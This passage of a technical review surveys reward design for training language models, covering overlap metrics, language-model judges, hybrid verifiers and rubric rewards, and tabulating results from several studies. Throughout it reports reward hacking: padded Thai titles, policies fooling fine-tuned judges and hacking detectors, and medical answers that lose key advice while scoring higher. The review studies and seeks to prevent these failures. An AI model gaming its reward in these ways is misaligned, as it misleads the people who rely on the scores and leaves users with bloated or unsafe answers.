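The remedy was to retrain the reward model in each round on the policy's latest translations. Accuracy rose to 3.28 in the second round but fell back to 3.06 in the third. For a standard translation dataset, the team therefore also trained the reward model to predict BLEU, as a check on wording. These are the results for English to Chinese, where COMETKiwi is a relative of COMET that doesn't use a reference:

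| Training | BLEU | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.50 | 65.41 |
| Supervised | 38.77 | 71.39 |
| Preference reward, round 1 | 33.34 | 69.64 |
| Preference reward, round 3 | 30.14 | 71.91 |
| Preference and predicted BLEU, round 1 | 34.76 | 69.12 |
| Preference and predicted BLEU, round 3 | 39.39 | 72.60 |

Without BLEU in the reward, BLEU had fallen below its starting value by the third round, while COMETKiwi was still rising. The translations may have become freer or less faithful, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. Adding predicted BLEU to the reward raised both metrics, so a word-matching score was useful here as a restraint on a semantic one, though it had seemed a hindrance in the exam study.

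### Thai titles five times too long

*Source-Grounded Semantic Reinforcement Learning for Low-Resource Target-Language Generation* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) shows how a semantic reward can encourage padding. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Thai titles for Chinese news. They had few Thai references, so they took the reward from a reranker, a model that search engines use to judge whether a document is relevant to a query. The Chinese text was the query and the Thai title was the document. The reward was the reranker's probability of answering "yes" rather than "no".

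A longer title can mention more of the article without becoming less relevant, so the reward resembles recall measured on ideas instead of words. The researchers tried several controls and had a language model rate the results on five qualities, including factual accuracy and conciseness.

| Reward | Average length (characters) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance, Thai text required | 866.6 | 1.704 |
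| With length and repetition penalties | 531.7 | 2.303 |
| With a limit based on the source's length | 179.7 | 1.444 |

The reference titles averaged 162.1 characters. The length penalty in the second row applies only when a title is at least 2.5 times as long as the median in its batch. If all the titles grow together, the median grows with them and the penalty never applies, which may be why the generated titles were still more than three times too long. The stricter limit fixed the length but lost much of the content.

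Su and colleagues fine-tuned the second model again on 10,000 reference titles to restore the format, rather than using any of the models as they were. A separate language model, deepseek-v4-flash, chose the result over the model without reinforcement learning in 72.3% of cases, so the policy had learned something useful about the source texts even from a reward it exploited.

They also tried embedding similarity as the reward. The titles stayed much shorter, since extra text doesn't necessarily bring an embedding closer to a fixed target. But the scores distinguished good titles from bad ones less clearly, and the final model was worse.

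### Testing with a different score

In each of these failures, the training score was high for wrong outputs, so it could not be used to detect them. Measured by BLEURT alone, the hotel sentences would have shown a 15% improvement. For the same reason, Su and colleagues did not use their reranker as the main test of the Thai titles.

A change of metric can even change which system comes first. Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to write peer reviews of scientific papers. Part of the reward came from POLAR, a model that scores how closely a review resembles a human one. The reward also included limits on length and penalties for stuffing in citations. The researchers then tested the reviews with POLAR and with a separate reranker:

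| Model | POLAR | Reranker |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | −2.36 | 0.795 |
| Qwen after training | −0.91 | 0.903 |
| GPT-5.2 | −2.05 | 0.948 |

The trained model improved on both scores, so the gain extended beyond the metric it was trained on. But it scored higher than GPT-5.2 only on POLAR.

A second automatic score may still miss the problem. In *RIVAL*, COMETKiwi rose from 66.27 to 66.49 between the second and third rounds of subtitle training, while GPT-4o's accuracy rating fell. Metrics that share a pre-trained model are also more likely to agree. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, BLEURT correlated especially closely with BERTScore, and both use BERT. COMET also correlated with another metric that, like COMET, is built on XLM-RoBERTa. If two such metrics miss the same kind of error, comparing them will not reveal it.

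## Do language-model judges make better rewards?

An LLM judge decides whether an answer is correct, so it can accept a paraphrase and reject an answer that leaves out "not". In most of the tests described earlier, judges agreed with people more often than overlap scores did. Judging is harder when the verdict is used as the reward, because training pushes the policy towards whatever the judge accepts, correct or not.

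### Four ways to use a judge

The simplest method is to give an existing language model the reference answer, the policy's answer and usually the question, and ask whether the two answers agree. The judge does not have to solve the problem itself.

Developers can also fine-tune a small model to judge answers, using examples with known verdicts. Such a verifier is called generative if it writes out its reasoning before the verdict, and discriminative if it gives only the verdict.

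A hybrid verifier runs a string rule first and asks a model for a second opinion only when the rule rejects an answer. Let a and b be the rule's false-positive and false-negative rates, and let c and d be the model's rates on the answers that the rule rejects. Then

$$\text{FPR}_{\text{hybrid}} = a + (1-a)\,c, \qquad \text{FNR}_{\text{hybrid}} = b\,d$$

A hybrid can only lower the rule's false-negative rate and can only raise its false-positive rate. Suppose the rule accepts no wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, while the model accepts 5% of the wrong answers it is given and rejects 40% of the correct ones. The hybrid then rejects 4% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones. Youden's index J rises only from 0.90 to 0.91, but more than half of the remaining error now comes from false positives, which a policy can learn to exploit.

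For questions with no single right answer, developers often use a rubric, which is a list of criteria written for that question. The judge marks each criterion k as met (s_k = 1) or not (s_k = 0), and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

### Rules and judges in mathematics

*From Accuracy to Robustness*, the most detailed comparison of rules and judges, used GPT-4o to label answers to problems from four mathematics datasets. The labels agreed closely with human verdicts (a kappa of 0.93 on 1,000 answers). The rules almost never accepted a wrong answer, but the most widely used one rejected about 5% of correct answers on the easiest dataset and 12% on the hardest. Rules also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solve problems whose answers are harder to match.

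The team then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using either a rule alone or a hybrid. The precision and recall figures come from a fixed set of answers to problems from the training dataset. The benchmark average covers six mathematics tests, including AIME 2024.

| Verifier | Precision | Recall | Benchmark average | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 99.5% | 93.5% | 55.0 | 15.3 |
| Rule and an untrained judge | 98.6% | 96.8% | 57.3 | 20.4 |
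| Rule and the same judge, fine-tuned | 98.3% | 97.3% | 55.6 | 17.8 |
| Rule and general-verifier | 99.4% | 98.7% | 57.0 | 18.4 |
| Rule and xVerify | 99.2% | 97.7% | – | 21.7 |

The untrained judge was a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. General-verifier (generative) and xVerify (discriminative) are small models that other groups had trained to check answers. Before training, the policy averaged 41.0.

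The rule had missed 6.5% of correct answers. The untrained judge recovered about half of these, and the policy gained 2.3 points. Longer training with the rule alone did not close this gap.

Fine-tuning the judge improved its accuracy but made it a worse reward. On answers the rule had rejected, the judge's average precision rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. For about 450 training steps, the reward stayed close to GPT-4o's verdicts on the same answers. Then the reward jumped, GPT-4o's verdicts fell steeply and the policy's accuracy collapsed. The table does not show the collapse because it reports the best checkpoint of each run. On a second mathematics dataset, the reward diverged at about step 400. The best checkpoint there averaged 55.5, below the 58.7 of the rule alone and the 60.6 of the rule with general-verifier.

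Judges can accept answers that have no content, and policies have learned to produce them. Discriminative verifiers rarely accepted such answers in the paper's tests. With xVerify in the hybrid, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. Discriminative verifiers may be harder to fool because they write no reasoning that a misleading answer could influence.

But general-verifier, a generative fine-tuned verifier, showed no sign of reward hacking in these runs. The work on exposure suggests that a judge's weakness matters only if the policy produces answers that trigger it. The table has only one run per verifier, so another run with general-verifier might have gone differently.

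Other studies also suggest that a judge's accuracy is only a rough guide to its value as a reward. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse than before training, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. In another study, xVerify was far more accurate than a rule-based checker but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

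### Rubrics that pay for mentions

If every criterion in a rubric rewards mentioning a particular point and all the weights are equal, the score is recall measured over those points instead of words, so padding never lowers it. A rubric can include negative criteria, but each one penalizes only a specific error, whereas any unmatched word lowers precision.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) sorted 12,956 criteria from real rubrics and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Only 8.6% depended on the response being correct or leaving something out.

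They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then compared the medical answers from the GPT-OSS-120B run with those of the untrained model. When the three models had the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Their ratings, on a scale of 1 to 7, changed as follows:

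| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The policy met more of the presence criteria (42.5%, up from 27.6%) but slightly fewer of the others (49.6%, down from 51.6%). Its answers became longer and made more claims, including more false ones. Recall rewards produce the same padding, which appeared here even though the judge understood the text. The evidence is correlational because Mahmoud and colleagues did not train on a rubric with a different balance of criteria.

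In other experiments, the policy fails to meet even the rubric. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The reward rose during training, but a panel of three stronger judges found that the policy met less of the rubric. In one example, the rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The response only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still awards the credit.

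To measure how common such errors were, they took 1,000 responses that had received credit for a criterion and used GPT-5.5 to delete the content the criterion required. As a control, they deleted only generic statements. The table shows how often the judge still awarded credit.

| Training judge | Required content deleted | Generic statements deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
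| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

GPT-4o-mini's verdict therefore depended very little on whether the required content was there. String matching does not have this weakness, because deleting the reference string from an answer drops its CEM score to 0.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows the incentive directly. Before any training, its researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how the rubric reward changed:

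| Edit | Change in reward (points) |
|---|---|
| Name a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Reword the answer without changing its meaning | about +1 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |

Each criterion is worth a fixed number of points however hard it is to meet, so a reminder to drink water can add as much to the score as the right decision about whether to go to hospital. An answer can therefore lose its most important advice, name one more item and score higher than before.

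The team then trained Qwen3-4B on this kind of reward. Its coverage, the score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria, rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness, measured by separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained policy answered the message "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires the model not to bury a referral in a long text.

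### Repairs for rubric rewards

A stronger judge removes many of the false credits. Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria for which the policy had gained credit since the last checkpoint and calculated the weighted share that all three panel models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. On HealthBench, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

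The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They gave full credit for meeting only part of a criterion, inferred claims the response had not made, and accepted a related topic in place of the required point. The preference for the untrained model's medical answers comes from the run with the stronger judge, so more accurate grading cannot make up for what the rubric leaves out.

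Stronger judges can also make the problem harder to detect. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies exploited judges of every size when the judges did not reason before answering. When the judge did reason, the policy learned to write answers that also fooled the separate, stronger model the researchers used to check for reward hacking.

A judge may also look safe only because training was short. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test in which researchers give the judge a known bias and watch whether the policy exploits it. Gupta and Joshi report that policies exploited six of eight such biases, taking from 68 to 478 steps to do so.

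#### Checking for evidence

Fan and Yoon changed what they asked the judge. For each criterion, the judge separately scores whether the response meets the requirement, whether it contains the required content, and whether evidence supports that content. The lowest of the three scores becomes the credit for that criterion. Their method also revises the wording and weights of the criteria during training, and adds a reward based on whether a small model can answer factual questions from the response alone.

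The full method scored higher than ordinary GRPO, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the evidence check. On PubMedQA, a test with definite answers, the gain was 6 to 20 points, depending on the model, but other variants of GRPO achieved most of it without the new reward. On the hardest HealthBench questions, Qwen3-4B scored 10.56 with ordinary GRPO and 13.02 with the full method. Removing the evidence check lowered the full method's score by 1.22 points. Each result comes from a single training run.

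#### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ignored a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. It scored all responses to the same prompt on the same criteria, so the comparison within a GRPO group remained fair. Dropout adds the most noise to responses whose advantage depends on a single criterion, so a trick that satisfies just one criterion should be harder to learn. Apart from the effect of GRPO's rescaling, it does not change which responses are favoured on average.

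GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward for Qwen3-8B, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy on separate benchmarks. The table gives Claude's scores.

| Training | Medicine, best | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| 30% dropped | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| 50% dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline more than it raised the peak. In science, even the better dropout run averaged 12 points below its own best score late in training. Dropping similar criteria together worked better than dropping them independently. If two criteria measure nearly the same thing and each is independently dropped 50% of the time, both disappear only 25% of the time, so a trick that satisfies them usually still earns reward. Dropping them as a pair removes both 50% of the time.

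In medicine, stopping at the best checkpoint would have worked at least as well as dropout, but finding that checkpoint required a judge that cost 20 times as much as the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in the prompt, then compare the probabilities it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap narrows as the policy learns what the rubric requires. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point at which the panel's score peaked.

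#### Grouping the criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* keeps the criteria's requirements but scores them in groups instead of adding them up one by one. Its protocol-level rubrics have two to five groups that follow the stages of a task, such as ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding where to send the patient. A group earns credit only if the response meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels its credit for an error such as delaying urgent care.

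Suppose a group has two easy criteria, each of which the policy meets 90% of the time, and a hard one that it meets 20% of the time. If these chances are independent, the value of improving on a criterion is proportional to the chance that the response meets the other two. That chance is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for an easy criterion and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the hard one. With a plain sum and equal weights, the same improvement on any of the three would be worth the same.

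| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewriting | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Protocol-level rubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly improved appropriateness, so length was not the main problem. In medicine, asking the judge to read the whole list and give one score was much simpler than the protocol-level rubric and worked about as well. In science, the protocol-level rubric recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness, while the simpler changes recovered at most 3.2.

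Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the decline in quality to gaps in the rubrics, while this paper attributes it to summing the criteria scores. This paper's results are consistent with both explanations. Changing how the criteria were combined recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost, but the best version still scored far below the untrained model. Some of the remaining loss may come from adding up the group scores, since the policy can still make up for failing one group of criteria by satisfying another.

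Supervised fine-tuning did better than any of these rewards in medicine. A model trained on example answers released with the rubrics scored 66.3 for appropriateness, and it scored slightly higher on HealthBench than the protocol-level method (35.1 against 34.7). But its score on MedQA, a medical exam, fell from 65.2 to 59.5, while the protocol-level method left that score almost unchanged.

### Cost, length and repeatability

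Computing an overlap score takes almost no compute, while a language-model judge has to be run on every response. The training runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used 64 prompts per step, eight responses per prompt and 300 steps, which makes 153,600 responses to grade. Developers therefore choose judges that need little compute, and Yang and colleagues' results show how such judges can fail.

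Hybrids use less compute because the model checks only the answers that the rule rejects. The hybrid in *From Accuracy to Robustness* added 25.7% to training time, and TinyV, the second checker described earlier, added about 6%. *RLAR*, which chooses a program or a reward model for each task, used about 80% fewer paid tokens than grading everything with GPT-5, and 75% fewer GPU hours.

Judges also tend to favour longer answers. In *RLAR*, after training with GPT-5 as the judge, Llama's answers were 33% longer and Qwen's were 37% longer. String scores can bias answer length in either direction, because recall rewards extra words while F1 and exact match penalize them. After training with task-specific rewards, including exact match for mathematics, Llama's answers were half as long as before.

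With the same software and settings, string rules always give the same verdict on a given answer, but a judge may not, especially if it samples its reasoning at random, as the reasoning judges in *From Accuracy to Robustness* did. Under GRPO, this inconsistency matters most when all the responses in a group are equally good, because a single rejection then gives the rejected response a large negative advantage. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, rewording an answer changed the reward by about one point on average. That is small compared with the 7.3 points for naming an item, but it could still change which of two similar responses scores higher.

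Averaging several judges reduces random errors but not the ones they share. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

### Which tasks suit a judge, a rule or a hybrid?

Rules have done better than language-model judges when the answer is a number or a multiple-choice letter, since correct answers then vary little in form, but training results are mixed. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, *RLAR*'s Qwen model scored 95.3% when trained with numeric matching and 92.0% with GPT-5 as the judge. Its Llama model scored 42.4% with matching, down from 60.5% before training, and 72.0% with the judge. Both models trained on a mixture of tasks, and Llama may have learned from the other rewards in the mixture to give short answers without working through the problem.

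Hybrids do better when the answer is a formula or a short scientific phrase. In the science experiment in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, the rule recognized only 47% of correct answers. The trained policies then took GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions:

| Verifier | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|
| No training | 36.4 |
| Rule alone | 41.4 |
| Rule and general-verifier | 45.0 |
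| Rule and the fine-tuned judge | 35.9 |

The choice of model for the second opinion mattered more than having a second opinion at all. After about 200 training steps, the fine-tuned judge's reward began to diverge from GPT-4o's judgments, and the policy trained on that reward ended up slightly worse than the untrained model. The researchers recommend using a discriminative verifier for the second opinion.

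A strong judge matters more when the answers are more complicated mathematical objects, such as matrices and piecewise functions. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) examined 168 answers on which a rule-based checker and OpenAI's o3 disagreed, and o3 was right about 94% of them. This comparison doesn't measure how often both were wrong. Training on such problems with GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier also improved results on AIME and GPQA-Diamond, whose answers are numbers or letters, so the policies had learned more than how to satisfy the judge. Aggarwal and colleagues also found that a judge trained on the policy's own responses made a better reward than a larger model that was only prompted.

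For short factual answers, a judge that sees a reference answer has worked best as a reward. In *Beyond Reasoning*, an exact-match reward produced at most 29% of the improvement that a judge reward did, and MaskSearch's judge reward clearly beat token recall. Names and dates can be written correctly in too many ways for a rule to cover, but the reference still gives the judge a definite answer to compare against.

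Neither kind of reward has a clear lead in translation. *RLAR* compared GPT-5 as the judge with a reward made up of half BLEU and half a learned translation metric. These are Llama's scores on the FLORES test:

| Training | BLEU | GPT-5's rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 20.4 | 82.5 |
| BLEU and learned metric | 26.6 | 70.7 |

Each reward improved the score it was based on and lowered the other. Without human ratings, there is no way to tell which translations were better.

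Training a model to do more than copy a reference on open-ended questions requires a judge or a reward model, but the results vary by subject. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges without a rubric compared policies trained on summed criteria with the untrained model. Both judges almost always preferred the trained policy for writing and leaned towards it for dialogue. Both preferred the untrained model in medicine, and they disagreed in science. A rubric that rewards mentions does the most harm when one decision matters more than everything else in the answer. On such questions, the protocol-level rubric and the single overall score did better than the other rubric rewards, although neither restored appropriateness to the untrained model's level.
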